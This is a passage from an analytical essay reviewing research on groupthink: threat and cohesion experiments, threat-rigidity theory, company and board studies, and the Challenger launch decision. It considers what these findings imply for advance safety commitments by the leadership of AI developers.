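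Unexpectedly, the cohesive groups under threat averaged less than 3, the score for the obvious solution of taking Joe off the line, so some of them must have proposed something worse. The researchers also graded the solutions that members said they had discussed and dropped. In the cohesive groups under threat, these averaged 2.93, which is better than what the groups adopted. In the cohesive groups without a threat, the dropped solutions averaged 2.02 and the adopted ones 3.40. This contrast has only thin statistical support, but it suggests that the threatened groups had reasonable ideas and then chose badly among them.

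### Did the groups feel threatened?

After the discussion, members rated how tense, apprehensive and stressed they had been, on seven-point scales. The researchers intended the camera to raise tension, but it did not do so consistently. Cohesive groups reported more tension under threat (2.47) than without it (2.01), while groups without cohesion reported less under threat (1.99) than without it (2.38). All four figures are low, so members generally do not seem to have been very frightened.

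The two conditions with the highest tension ratings also had the worst solutions. Tension may impair a group's thinking whatever its source, in which case the shared label mattered only because it made the camera more worrying. Or a bad discussion may have made members tense, since they answered the questions afterward. Turner and colleagues considered a related explanation, that a little arousal helps a group and too much hurts it. They rejected it, partly because a further analysis based on members' own reports of threat did not support it.

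The check on cohesion also failed, because members with a shared label did not rate their groups as more cohesive than members without one did. Members who had faced the camera rated their groups as more cohesive than those who had not, averaging 6.08 against 5.71, so the threat may have drawn people together a little.

The second experiment, with 72 students, tested whether the labels or the questions were at fault. The students again spent five minutes listing similarities or differences, then answered the original questions and two established questionnaires on cohesion. The labeled groups scored higher on both questionnaires (17.59 against 15.16 out of a possible 21 on one, and 29.14 against 26.5 out of 36 on the other), while the original questions again showed no difference. The labels evidently raised cohesion, and the original questions were too blunt to detect it. But people who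 had just listed their differences still liked one another fairly well. The experiments therefore compared friendly groups of near-strangers with slightly friendlier ones, whereas the ferry directors had been friends for decades.

### Worse decisions without more symptoms

The cohesive groups under threat did not show the most symptoms of groupthink, although they should have if Janis was right about how the harm comes about. Threat and cohesion each affected a few symptoms separately, and not always in the direction he expected. Members who faced the camera listed more favorable thoughts about their solution, which resembles collective rationalization. But they also reported being slightly less annoyed with dissenters and slightly less inclined to stop searching once they had an acceptable answer. Neither threat nor cohesion changed how many facts, objectives or alternatives members could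 list afterward.

In the first videotape experiment, only rationalization clearly increased with threat, and in the third even that effect disappeared. These results offer little support for the conclusion of Choi and Kim (1999), who studied company teams in crisis and wrote that, in the laboratory research, external threat, particularly time pressure, appears to promote the symptoms of groupthink.

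Turner and colleagues pointed out that people affected by groupthink may not notice it or admit to it. A group that had domesticated its doubters, as Thomson said President Johnson's advisers had, would rate itself as tolerant on a questionnaire. This defense is reasonable, but it also means that a questionnaire cannot confirm groupthink, and that an observer would have to count withheld facts, as Flowers did.

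The argument for binding AI developers in advance relies on two premises, that threatened groups suppress dissent and that their decisions suffer for it. Here the decisions were worse, but the cohesive groups reported less self-censorship, and nobody seems to have held much back. If the same thing happens in companies, a leadership team could discuss its options openly and still choose badly when a rival threatens it.

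### An excuse for failure

The third experiment used 123 students in 41 groups, all with shared labels. Some groups faced no threat, while others faced the camera and signed a release form for the tape. To rule out the possibility that members were worried only about themselves, the researchers promised to hide every face and showed a sample photograph with black squares over the heads. They also told these groups that a poor decision, as well as a poor discussion, could put their tape into the training sessions.

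A third set of groups faced the same threat but had an excuse. Synthesizer music played while they worked, and the experimenter told them that it would probably distract them and harm their performance. A sign in view of the camera announced the music, because earlier research had found that an excuse helps only if the people judging the performance know about it. In a trial with 40 other groups, the music did not affect the solutions.

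| Condition (all groups cohesive) | Average score | Reported threat (5–35) | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| No threat | 3.66 | 11.2 | 19.7 |
| Threat | 2.17 | 14.7 | 26.0 |
| Threat and an excuse | 3.68 | 15.4 | 28.6 |

This time the videotaped groups did report feeling more threatened. Groups under threat again made worse decisions, but having an excuse appeared to eliminate this effect.

The researchers interpreted this as evidence that groupthink is an effort to protect the group's image, which they called social identity maintenance. People who see themselves as members of a group want to think well of it. When something threatens to expose the group as incompetent, they focus on defending its image, both to others and to themselves, and make a worse decision.

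The excuse matters because of what psychologists call self-handicapping. A student who fears failing an exam may go out drinking the night before so that he can blame the hangover. In a 1981 experiment by Melvin Snyder and colleagues, people who had struggled with unsolvable anagrams did worse on the next set, unless the experimenters played music and described it as distracting. The music gave them something to blame, so they no longer needed to fail on purpose. Turner and colleagues predicted that a threatened group would behave the same way.

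### Is the group protecting its image?

The evidence for this account is weaker than it looks in the table. The published test compares the groups under threat with the other two conditions combined, and it is significant (p < .04). Working back from that result gives a standard error of about 0.8 points for the difference between any two conditions. The excuse improved the average by 1.51 points, which is less than two standard errors. The finding that an excuse helps therefore rests on a single comparison that would fall just short of significance if tested alone.

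The finding that threat harms cohesive groups is on firmer ground because two experiments tested it. The loss was 1.01 points on the seven-point scale in one and 1.49 in the other. Weighting the experiments by precision gives a combined loss of about 1.2 points, with a standard error of about 0.5. That is moderate evidence for a fairly large effect, since 1.2 points is more than the difference in score between taking Joe off the line and promoting him.

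Esser preferred a simpler explanation, that the excuse helped members cope with the stress of the decision. He concluded that a group can avoid groupthink if it has less damaging ways of coping. This is closer to the view of Janis, who saw the symptoms as a way of keeping calm. However, the groups with an excuse reported as much threat as the groups without one, so if the music helped them cope, it did not make them feel less threatened.

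The claim that groups handicap themselves has a similar weakness, since nobody observed them doing it. Groups under threat took six minutes longer than unthreatened groups, which does not look like a lack of effort. They could have been making excuses for themselves in some other way, or spending the extra time worrying.

Group members may also have been protecting their own image rather than the group's. Snyder's anagram solvers worked alone and also did better with an excuse, so self-protection could be enough to explain the result. To show that the group's image mattered, the researchers would have needed threatened groups without a shared label, some with the music and some without. The first experiment gives a little evidence that it did, because threatened groups without a label did best of all, which is hard to explain if each member was simply defending his or her own reputation.

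Turner and Pratkanis (2014), in *Preventing Groupthink Risk through Deliberative Discussion*, again gave every three-person group a shared identity and put half of them under a collective threat. Half the groups also received strategies for deliberating. Threatened groups without the strategies again made the worst decisions, but threatened groups with them made the best. So threat can apparently energize a group to decide better when it has a good method. But a theory that blames missing procedures would predict this improvement as readily as one that blames image protection. All these demonstrations also come from one pair of researchers and their collaborators.

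If groups do protect their image, some of Janis's remedies could make groupthink worse. The 1992 article warned that a second-chance meeting, an outside expert or a devil's advocate might strengthen the threat, since each could lead the group to discover that it was wrong. *Social Identity Maintenance Prescriptions for Preventing Groupthink* (Turner and Pratkanis, 1994) argued that prevention should both reduce the pressure to protect the group's identity and stimulate intellectual conflict.

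An advance commitment might work as an excuse of this kind. Leaders who halt a model's training because a published rule requires it can say that they kept their word. Leaders who halt it on their own judgment may seem to admit that their safeguards fell short or that they lost their nerve. Fear of how he would look also influenced Schlesinger in 1961. But nobody has tested whether a rule can have the same effect as the music, and a team whose model falls just below the threshold can use the rule as an excuse to go ahead without thinking further.

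### Threat and rigidity

Other researchers have argued that threat is harmful regardless of a group's image. Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981), in *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, proposed that individuals, groups and organizations all react to threat in much the same way. They take in less information, from fewer channels, and control passes to fewer, more senior people. Both changes push them toward whatever response they know best. Amabile and Conti (1999), who used the theory to study a company that was cutting jobs, explain that it covers any external event in which people see impending harm to their vital interests, which would include a rival's new ship on the ferry route.

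In their thesis, Staw and colleagues suggested that threat, not cohesion, might start groupthink, because every case from which Janis built his theory involved an external threat. The videotape experiments count against the simple form of this idea, because groups that faced a threat without a shared label made the best decisions in the first experiment.

But Staw and his coauthors expected threat to make a group more cohesive only if the group blames the threat on something outside and believes that it can win. Members would then support the existing leader and press one another to conform. If the group blames its own failings, or expects to lose, they expected weaker cohesion, unstable leadership and more dissent. This seems to contradict Janis, who paired threat with a loss of hope, but the two accounts can fit together if they refer to different hopes. The ferry directors may be confident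 that sailing in May will beat their rival, and also have no hope of finding a better plan.

The videotape threat falls partly on each side of this distinction, because it came from outside but could expose the group's own incompetence. Under the thesis, groups that blamed themselves should have become less cohesive, but in the first experiment the groups that faced the camera reported slightly more cohesion.

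Staw and his coauthors based their argument on other people's studies, many of them done on individuals in the 1940s and 1950s, and they called their conclusions speculative. Gladstein and Reilly tested the thesis on groups in 1985, using a management simulation. Groups under threat did process less information, but control did not become concentrated among fewer members.

A laboratory experiment with the US Navy further complicates the claim about control. Driskell and Salas (1991), in *Group Decision Making Under Stress*, told 78 trainees at a technical school that each would work with a partner, whom they saw on a screen. The partner was either a higher-ranking lieutenant or a lower-ranking seaman. On each of 25 slides, a trainee chose which of two checkerboard patterns had more white in it, saw the partner's choice, and then made a final decision. The patterns had no right answer, and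 the researchers arranged for the partner to disagree most of the time. To create stress, they told some trainees that tear gas would enter the room, as in a drill, and that only the trainee's own final score would count for the team. No gas was released.

| Trainee's rank relative to partner | Kept own answer, no stress | Kept own answer, under stress |
|---|---|---|
| Lower | 57% | 41% |
| Higher | 73% | 60% |

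Under stress, the higher-ranking trainees listened more to a subordinate, and the lower-ranking trainees gave way more to a superior, by about the same amount. If stress concentrated control at the top, the higher-ranking trainees should have become more stubborn. But the lower-ranking trainees kept their own answer in only two out of five disagreements. A leader who listens more in a crisis gains little if subordinates have already dropped their own views. Driskell and Salas describe a study of simulated landings in which captains pretended to be partly incapacitated, and a quarter of the flights "crashed" because the first officer did not take over.

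The checkerboard task probably exaggerates how open both ranks are to other opinions, because someone unsure of a judgment with no right answer has more reason to adopt another person's view than a leader defending an announced plan. *The power dynamics of crisis decision-making teams* tested 40 teams of three with more distinct roles: a leader, an expert and a member without power. Members were more likely to name the expert as the most influential person when the expert was competent, and the leader was more likely to dominate when the expert was incompetent. Neither experiment supports the idea that a crisis automatically puts the leader in control of the group.

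The evidence that threat harms thinking is stronger, and one simulation suggests that it can do so without cohesion. *Perceived Threat, Cohesion, and Group Problem Solving in Intergroup Conflict* followed simulated groups that were in conflict over values and competing for scarce resources, a situation closer to commercial rivalry than the videotape experiments were. Groups whose sense of threat rose sharply became worse at solving problems, whether their cohesion rose or stayed the same. Groups with high and rising cohesion also became worse, however much their sense of threat increased. In the first videotape experiment, by contrast, threat or cohesion alone went with better decisions.

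The two sets of results may differ because the simulation tracked changes in members' feelings of threat and cohesion instead of assigning them. A group that is solving problems badly has reason to feel more threatened, so poor problem solving could have increased the sense of threat, not the other way around. The kind of threat may also matter. A camera puts a group's reputation at risk for an hour, while an opponent competing for the same resources keeps acting, so members have to follow its moves as well as do their own work. If the simulation is the better guide, a determined rival could impair problem solving even in a leadership team whose members barely know each other.

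In a recent review, *Old Habits Die Hard*, DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues (2025) found that researchers had used threat-rigidity theory widely without keeping to its assumptions and core arguments, which may explain why the picture remains unclear. They asked future researchers to specify which threats produce rigidity and under what conditions. That basic question is still open four decades after the thesis appeared, and any forecast about AI developers depends on the answer.

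Rigidity may also be less common and less harmful than the name implies. Staw and his coauthors thought a familiar response could be right when conditions change gradually, and dangerous mainly when they change so radically that old lessons no longer apply. *Threat Rigidity or Threat Action?* argues that established firms facing a new technology respond actively and inventively instead of clinging to the old one. An AI developer threatened by a rival may be just as inventive about its next model. But the threat would also strengthen its familiar response, which is to build faster, so the company can look energetic to outsiders while its leaders consider fewer and fewer reasons to wait.

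### Avoiding a failure or chasing a success

All these researchers threatened people with a loss. Paul 't Hart argued that groupthink comes in two types, and only one begins with a threat. In Type I, a group tries to avoid a failure it sees coming, and its members help one another avoid thinking about it. In Type II, a group pursues a great success and becomes too optimistic about its chances. Esser reports that 't Hart, who studied the Iran–Contra affair, classified it as Type II because the officials ignored the risks of a scheme they expected to work.

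The ferry directors might sail in May to avoid a failure, because they believe the rival will otherwise ruin them, or to achieve a success, because they believe the first ship on the route will dominate it for a generation. An outsider who saw only the sailing date could not tell which type they were.

The experiments bear mostly on the first type, and the few results on opportunity give little support for extending them to the second. Fodor and Smith's prize had no effect, though a small prize is very different from a chance to dominate an industry. *Organizational Actions in Response to Threats and Opportunities*, a study of companies, found that threats had the effects that earlier theories predicted but opportunities did not. It measured what organizations did, not how their leaders deliberated, so it cannot rule out overoptimism among those leaders.

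A commercial race contains both. A company that has fallen behind fears losing its customers, staff and investors, while a company in front can imagine a prize large enough to excuse conduct it would otherwise reject. The leader also has reason to fear being overtaken if it stands still. Some threat is therefore likely at every AI developer, including the most successful one, so Type I is the safer assumption. But a team can switch frames within a week, when a rival releases a better model or the team gets its own test results.

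The framing matters because theories disagree about how threat affects risk-taking. Prospect theory holds that people gamble to escape a sure loss, which implies that threatened leaders will take bold chances. The threat-rigidity thesis implies that they will fall back on what they know. *Cognitive Underpinnings of Institutional Persistence and Change* (George, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2006) tried to reconcile the two for organizations whose legitimacy is at stake. It argued that decision makers who cannot tell whether a change is a threat or an opportunity will alter either the substance of what they do or its symbols, but not both. An AI developer could do this by publishing a stricter safety framework while keeping its training schedule unchanged. This is a theoretical argument about institutions, and nobody has tested it on AI companies.

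The two types also need different things from an advance commitment. Leaders trying to avoid a failure may know that the danger is real but dread the embarrassment of stopping, so a rule helps them if it makes stopping respectable. Leaders chasing a success may not feel threatened at all and, like the members McCauley classed as persuaded, will be slow to conclude that the rule's condition has been met. The rule will be of little use to them unless someone outside the team decides when the condition applies.

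## Company teams in crisis and at the top

Company teams, unlike laboratory groups, have to live with their decisions and with one another, but researchers have rarely looked for groupthink in them. In the late 1990s Jin Nam Choi and Myung Un Kim found only three brief anecdotes about work teams, published by Manz and Sims in 1982, so they collected their own data.

### Thirty teams and their crises

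Choi and Kim (1999), in *The Organizational Application of Groupthink and Its Limitations in Organizations*, surveyed 108 employees from 30 teams at five large corporations. The teams worked in areas such as sales, planning and finance. Each team met briefly to agree on a crisis from the past year that had involved most of its members and brought threat, surprise and time pressure. Members then separately rated questionnaire statements about the crisis on a six-point scale.

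The teams described 28 crises, including a typhoon that delayed a gas shipment, a fire at a franchise gas station, the sudden closure of a company's main bank, and media reports of price cheating. Only one crisis was caused by a competitor, which had opened a new branch.

The questionnaire had one statement for each of six of Janis's eight symptoms of groupthink, leaving out mindguards and stereotypes of outsiders. It also covered six of his seven decision defects. Members also rated how well they had worked with one another and with the rest of the company, and how well the crisis had ended.

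### Why the symptom scale failed

The usual measure of a scale's reliability is Cronbach's alpha. For k questions whose answers correlate with one another at r on average, and are about equally spread out, it is

α = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Researchers generally want a scale's internal consistency to be at least 0.70, and most of Choi and Kim's scales reached that level. The six symptoms of groupthink scored 0.25, which implies an average correlation of only about 0.05 between symptoms. An observer who knew that a team criticized its doubters could infer almost nothing about whether it also felt invulnerable.

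Choi and Kim then used factor analysis, which looks for sets of questions whose answers rise and fall together. The six symptoms fell into two sets.

| Symptom | What the statement described | Set |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure on dissenters | Members criticized people who questioned the solution | Silencing |
| Collective rationalization | The team explained away contrary information | Silencing |
| Self-censorship | Most members held back objections to keep the team united | Silencing |
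| Belief in the group's morality | Members believed their solution was ethically right | Confidence |
| Illusion of unanimity | All members agreed completely with the solution | Confidence |
| Illusion of invulnerability | Members were confident they could produce good solutions | Confidence |

Choi and Kim named the sets "concurrence seeking" and "group identity". This section calls them "silencing" and "confidence" because Janis used concurrence-seeking for the drive behind all the symptoms. Reliability rose to 0.67 for silencing but only to 0.45 for confidence. By the same formula, the silencing questions correlated with one another at about 0.40 and the confidence questions at about 0.21. Questions from different sets correlated at about −0.12, so the original scale had been adding together two slightly opposed measures.

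Janis would not have expected unanimity to fall on the opposite side from self-censorship. But the statement about complete agreement is also true of a team that has argued the matter out and really does agree, and a team can be confident of producing good solutions without the recklessness that Janis meant by invulnerability. The survey shows that ordinary confidence differs from silencing, but it is much weaker evidence about illusions, because nobody checked whether the agreement or the confidence was justified.

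### What went with success

If the same person rates a team's confidence and its success, a good mood can raise both scores. To reduce this problem, Choi and Kim randomly divided each team in two and correlated one half's answers on each topic with the other half's answers on the next. Asterisks mark correlations that would arise by chance less than once in 20 such surveys.

| | Decision defects | Reported success |
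|---|---|---|
| Silencing | 0.44* | −0.19 |
| Confidence | −0.41* | 0.47* |
| Decision defects | – | −0.21 |
| Contact with the rest of the company | −0.13 | 0.56* |

Teams that silenced doubts weighed their options less carefully, as Janis predicted, but they did not report significantly worse results. Confident teams reported fewer defects and better results, although Janis would have expected three symptoms of groupthink to have the opposite effect.

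In the survey, silencing was only weakly linked to results. With 30 teams, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.5, a substantial harm, to about 0.2, a slight benefit, so the survey does not establish whether silencing worsens outcomes. Decision defects did not significantly predict outcomes either.

The link between confidence and success has a different weakness, because everyone answered after the crisis was over. Choi and Kim warn that people who have come through a crisis well may remember themselves as competent, ethical and united even if they were not. Splitting each team in half lowered the correlation from 0.65 to 0.47, so individual moods did explain some of it. But both halves still knew how the crisis had ended, and they agreed about it almost perfectly. Members also rated their own success, including their satisfaction with it, and a team that had fallen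 apart in its crisis could not have answered at all.

Biased memory probably does not explain everything. The statements about silencing are at least as unflattering as the statements about confidence are flattering. If members had simply let the outcome shape their memory of the whole episode, silencing should have been associated with failure about as strongly as confidence was with success.

Confidence may have helped because many of these crises called for quick work more than for a difficult choice. Choi and Kim suggest that feeling capable and united gives a team energy to carry out its decision. They also note that Longley and Pruitt, early critics of Janis, argued in 1980 that seeking agreement does harm only when it comes before a group has considered the critical options. A confident crew may cope better if the ferry's gearbox fails at sea in August, but the same confidence would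 not help the directors decide in February whether the ship should sail. Deciding whether to release an AI model is more like the directors' decision.

Other research gives more reason to worry about confidence. Whyte blamed reckless decisions on a group's excessive faith in what it can do together, which is close to the belief that Choi and Kim credit with helping teams. In the presidential crises that Schafer and Crichlow re-examined, groups that overestimated themselves made more errors in handling information. These findings can be compatible with Choi and Kim's, because "overestimated" means the confidence was misplaced, though that is easy to see in hindsight. Choi and Kim suspected that moderate confidence helps a team and extreme confidence hurts it, but did not test this.

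Contact with the rest of the company was most strongly correlated with success. Teams scored high on contact if they communicated well with other teams and executives and got information, resources and support from them. Such contact is nearly the opposite of insulation, which laboratory researchers have hardly tested. But executives may more readily support a team that is already doing well. A leadership team also has no executives above it, so the nearest equivalents would be the board's outside directors, regulators and independent experts.

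Choi and Kim studied only teams in crisis, so their data cannot show whether threat increases silencing or confidence. They regarded the split as exploratory because they found it only after the original scale had failed. Another survey would have to find the same split in new teams before anyone could rely on it.

### Seven companies in success and failure

Choi and Kim's respondents mostly dealt with problems below boardroom level. Peterson, Owens and colleagues (1998), in *Group Dynamics in Top Management Teams*, studied the top teams of seven Fortune 500 companies, each at a time when the company was succeeding and a time when it was failing. Comparing a company with itself removes some of the differences between companies, such as their industry, although the market and some of the managers may have changed in between.

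The researchers used a Q-sort, as in the study of ten foreign-policy decisions, to compare each team with ideal profiles of groupthink and of vigilant decision making. The groupthink profile correlated substantially with the failing teams and the vigilant profile with the successful ones. This supports the premise that a poor process goes with poor results in business too.

Peterson and colleagues also tested ideal profiles drawn from other frameworks, and these distinguished success from failure better than Janis's did. Janis's profiles did worse partly because some traits appeared in the opposite kind of team. Successful teams took risks, were cohesive and had strong, opinionated leaders, all of which belong to the groupthink profile. Some failing teams debated so much that they split into factions, although debate belongs to the vigilant profile. A Q-sort correlation covers the whole set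 of statements, so a failing team that is divided or weakly led matches Janis's profile of failure less closely.

The cohesion of the successful teams is consistent with the laboratory results, which gave little reason to worry about cohesion by itself. Their opinionated leaders are harder to reconcile with the experiments, where directive leadership made groups discuss fewer facts. But a leader can hold strong views and still wait to hear everyone else's, and a Q-sort statement about strength of opinion may not distinguish such a leader from a directive one. Success may also have given these leaders the authority to be blunt.

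Hindsight may also have shaped the historical accounts that the coders used, making a domineering leader look bold if the company prospered. *Teamwork Leads to Business Success*, a trade magazine article by Adams, reports a related study that used historical accounts of nine companies, including Eastman Kodak. The study concluded that a healthy top team contributed more to financial success than a chief executive with a strong personality. In a comparison of only seven or nine companies, one or two vivid histories could change the result.

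Peterson and his coauthors defined success as satisfying "strategic constituencies", the groups whose support a company needs. That is reasonable for a consumer business, but by that measure an AI developer could be successful if its investors and customers were pleased with a model that put other people at risk. This makes the overlap between successful teams and the groupthink profile matter more, because boldness and unity might help a company reach its goals without making those goals safe for anyone outside it.

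### One condition or several

If groupthink is a single condition, its symptoms should tend to appear together. Researchers have tried several questionnaires but disagree on how many things they measure. Choi and Kim found that six symptoms formed two sets, while Esser found that all eight, measured with the Groupthink Index, formed three. According to Aldag and Fuller, the scales that Montanari and Moorhead published in 1989 reduced the eight symptoms to five and the seven decision defects to three. Montanari and Moorhead concluded that Janis's scheme "lacks sufficient stability". Their sample of 61 was too small to analyze the antecedents, symptoms and defects together, as a test of the whole pattern would require.

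A defender of Janis can say that ordinary teams are the wrong place to look for groupthink. If full groupthink is rare, a survey of 30 office teams might include no real case, and the symptoms would appear separately for everyday reasons, just as few people with a fever would also have a rash in a town without measles. This view fits Janis's 1989 rule that an investigator must find practically all the symptoms to diagnose groupthink. The defense is coherent, but it makes groupthink a much smaller danger than its reputation suggests. It would also leave no reason to expect groupthink at a given AI developer merely because its leaders are close and worried about a rival.

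Choi and Kim used only one statement to measure each symptom, so poor measurement may be hiding a real pattern, as with the Groupthink Index. Better measurement does not seem to produce more support for the model, however. Park (2000), in *A comprehensive empirical investigation of the relationships among variables*, videotaped 64 groups of four, coded their discussions and included all 24 of the model's variables. This was the experiment that confirmed only two of 23 predictions.

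Another difficulty is that team averages hide differences between members. *Do groupthink symptoms reflect a single social influence process?* reports that some members of a decision-making group come to accept its view while others only comply, and that people in the minority and the majority feel different amounts of pressure. If four ferry directors are sincerely convinced and the finance director feels bullied, the average shows a board under mild pressure, though no director feels that way.

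Aldag and Fuller asked which symptoms would distinguish groupthink if a group needed only some of them to qualify. Belief that a decision is right and pressure to reach consensus are common in many groups and sometimes useful. They thought self-censorship and mindguards better distinguished groupthink from other group processes. Choi and Kim's results partly support this, since self-censorship was in the group of symptoms associated with decision defects, but their questionnaire did not cover mindguards.

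Companies should therefore be careful with any single groupthink score. Esser notes that a publisher of training materials sells a questionnaire for assessing trainees' groupthink tendencies, and researchers have kept trying to build better ones. Baptist (2015), in *Measuring Predictors of Groupthink*, set out to develop a scale that related groupthink to factors including cohesion, directive leadership, anxiety, trust and a group's belief in its own abilities. A leadership team could score high on such a scale because nobody dares to contradict the chief executive, which is a reason for alarm, or only because its members trust one another and think they are good at their jobs.

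### Boards that keep a failing strategy

Newer field research has mostly moved away from Janis's full model and studied silence or closeness directly. Westphal and Bednar (2005), in *Pluralistic ignorance in corporate boards and firms' strategic persistence*, asked why boards stay with a strategy when a company is doing badly. Pluralistic ignorance, which Richard Schanck described in 1932, is the mistaken belief of private doubters that they are alone. According to a summary in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Westphal and Bednar surveyed outside directors (board members who are not company executives) at more than 200 midsized public corporations and found that pluralistic ignorance was one reason boards persist with poor strategies.

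Directors can stay silent without any pressure on dissenters if each assumes that the others are content. They don't have to be close friends, and each may have a fairly realistic view of the company. In PEERS, the group described at the start of the summary, several members agreed that a plan was unlawful as soon as one of them said so. The group began to fall apart in the turmoil that followed, so its members had had some reason to keep quiet.

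*Set up for a Fall*, based on surveys of American chief executives, other top managers and directors between 2001 and 2007, makes silencing and confidence harder to separate. Chief executives who received a great deal of flattery and agreement were less likely to change strategy when their companies performed poorly. The paper's explanation is that flattery makes leaders overconfident in their own judgment. Further analyses suggested that this persistence could prolong the poor performance and make the board more likely to eventually dismiss the chief executive.

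So confidence can be harmless in a team whose members say what they think, but dangerous in a leader whose colleagues do not. Responses to Choi and Kim's statements could not distinguish the two cases, because a flattered chief executive would also report that everyone agreed and that the team could produce good solutions. Asking the leaders of an AI developer how sure they are would therefore reveal little about the risk. It would be more useful to know when someone last told them they were wrong, and what happened to that person.

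Research on closeness is mixed. *Board groupthink*, by Coles, Daniel and Naveen, uses how much directors have interacted as a sign of groupthink, on the theory that interaction breeds cohesion and cohesion breeds groupthink. It finds no general harm to company value, but it does find harm in dynamic industries, which grow fast, innovate heavily, face rising competition or have many mergers. AI development fits that description well. However, most laboratory studies failed to find the link between cohesion and groupthink that the measure assumes. Directors who have spent years together might also do worse in a changing industry because they share outdated knowledge.

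Closeness looks better when researchers measure what colleagues do together. In a survey of 116 top teams, *Top management team behavioral integration, decision quality, and organizational decline* reports that teams with more behavioral integration, meaning that members share information and decide jointly, made better strategic decisions, and their organizations declined less. *Fast and high quality decision making*, a later field study, found that this integration makes decisions both faster and better, although uncertainty about the decision affects how well it works. Much of this evidence comes from members' own ratings, so successful teams may remember their teamwork too favorably. Even so, a team that shares information freely is easy to tell apart from one whose members stay silent.

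*Business model innovation decisions* (Mueller-Saegebrecht, 2024) used qualitative evidence to study how managers decide whether to change the way a company makes money. It found that biases arising from managers' interactions shape these decisions, and it stressed the value of risk-averse board members. Having them on a board would not help much if each assumed that no other director shared their caution.

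Pluralistic ignorance suggests a modest advance commitment. A board could agree that whenever a model reaches a stated level of danger, or a competitor's release prompts a change of schedule, each director will, before anyone speaks, privately write down whether to go ahead. The rule would leave the decision open, but directors with doubts would learn that others shared them before the discussion gave them a reason to hide their own. None of these field studies tested such a rule.

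## The Challenger launch: a faulty group or a faulty organization

On the evening of January 27, 1986, 34 people in three states, linked only by telephone, had to decide whether to launch the space shuttle *Challenger* the next morning. Psychologists treat the decision to launch as a standard case of groupthink. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who spent most of ten years on the records, thinks the trouble lay in the organization and began long before the call. If she is right, a rule that binds a few leaders at an AI developer may do little good, because the staff who supply their evidence can misjudge it first.

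### The night before the launch

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints in the shuttle's two booster rockets. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the contractor that built the boosters, feared that the cold forecast for launch morning would stop the rings from sealing. They advised NASA not to launch below 53°F (12°C).

Vaughan (1997), in *Targets for Firefighting Safety*, describes what followed. Managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama angrily challenged the advice. Thiokol's staff left the call to confer, and four of its managers reversed the recommendation. When they returned, Marshall's managers asked whether anyone had anything to add, and nobody spoke. The temperature at liftoff was 36°F (2°C), according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. The shuttle broke apart after 73 seconds, killing all seven people aboard.

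The launch decision appears to show Janis's symptoms of groupthink. Marshall's managers put pressure on dissenters, the engineers censored themselves, and everyone took silence for agreement. The presidential commission that investigated the accident also found that managers had not told their superiors about the dispute, which looks like the work of mindguards.

### Counting statements in the commission's report

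Esser and Lindoerfer (1989), in *Groupthink and the space shuttle Challenger accident*, tried to replace such impressions with a count. They searched the commission's report for every statement that bore on an antecedent, symptom or decision defect of groupthink, and marked each as evidence that the element was present or absent. Of the 88 statements they scored, twice as many supported groupthink as opposed it, roughly 59 to 29. The ratio rose in the last 24 hours before the launch and then stayed high.

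Esser and Lindoerfer's method has one advantage over Janis's, since they recorded evidence against groupthink as well as for it. But Aldag and Fuller point out that none of the 88 statements concerned cohesion, which Janis thought necessary for groupthink. Esser and Lindoerfer could only speculate that the group was close-knit.

They also had no comparison case, and they conceded that any theory of poor decision making might fit the many defects they found. A comparison was possible, because NASA had called off launches before. If the papers on a canceled launch also contained two statements for groupthink to every one against, the *Challenger* ratio would not help explain the launch. Aldag and Fuller note that the rise in the last day could be simple convergence on a solution, which happens whenever a group is about to decide. The commission wrote its report because of a disaster, so the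 report is open to the same hindsight bias as Janis's choice of failures.

Esser summarizes two other studies of the launch, one by Moorhead, Ference and Neck (1991) and one of his own from 1995. Both were ordinary case analyses that relied mainly on the commission's report.

| Elements found | Moorhead, Ference and Neck | Esser, 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| Antecedents (of 7) | 3: cohesion, insulation, a leader who promotes a solution | 6: all but similarity of members |
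| Symptoms (of 8) | 8 | 5: all but invulnerability, belief in the group's morality, stereotypes |
| Decision defects (of 7) | 5 | 7 |

Both concluded that groupthink was involved, but agreed on only three of the antecedents and five of the symptoms. Whether this confirms the theory depends on how much of the theory an investigator has to find.

### The strong and weak readings

Aldag and Fuller distinguish a strong and a weak reading of groupthink theory. On the strong reading, a case supports the theory only if every element of Janis's chain appears. On the weak reading, some of the elements are enough, and Janis's causal order is only a suggestion. Esser and Lindoerfer defend a version of the weak reading. They treat groupthink as a syndrome that an investigator recognizes by its overall pattern, as a doctor may recognize a disease in a patient who lacks one of its usual signs.

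The strong reading is perhaps too easy to refute. Neither study in the table would meet its standard, and neither would Watergate, Janis's own favorite example, where he found only seven of the eight symptoms. Esser fairly argues for leniency because some symptoms cannot arise in some situations. For example, a group without an enemy has nobody to stereotype, and mindguards have little to do where no outside information exists.

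The weak reading has the opposite fault, because it makes groupthink too easy to diagnose. Suppose each of the eight symptoms appears, independently, in 30% of ordinary meetings. An investigator who requires only three symptoms will diagnose groupthink in about 45% of those meetings, while one who requires at least seven will do so in about one in 800. Writers who apply the label casually are closer to the first investigator. Turner and Pratkanis list some decisions that people have attributed to groupthink, including Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union, Ford's decision to market the Edsel and a drug company's decision to sell thalidomide.

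A group that decides well doesn't refute the weak reading either. In 1992 Neck and Moorhead studied the jury that tried the carmaker John DeLorean for drug trafficking. They found five of the seven antecedents but no symptoms or defects, and concluded that the jury had avoided groupthink by using methodical procedures. That is plausible, but on a reading this flexible, a bad decision by a group with most of the antecedents confirms the theory, while a good one can be explained by a safeguard.

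The weak reading would be testable if the investigator specified, before examining the case, which elements can arise in it, how many must appear, and what evidence would count against them. For *Challenger*, those elements would have to include cohesion, and the published evidence for it is thin.

### Following the rules into a disaster

Vaughan set out to study the launch as an example of an organization that broke rules to reach its goals, because the commission had described managers who knew the launch was risky and broke safety rules to keep to the schedule. Vaughan (2004), in *Theorizing disaster*, recalls that she chose the three most controversial alleged violations and found that all three actions complied with NASA's rules. She then reconstructed every decision about the boosters from 1977 to 1985, using the National Archives' collection of more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents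 and transcripts of 160 interviews. Nearly 60% of the people interviewed had never testified to the commission.

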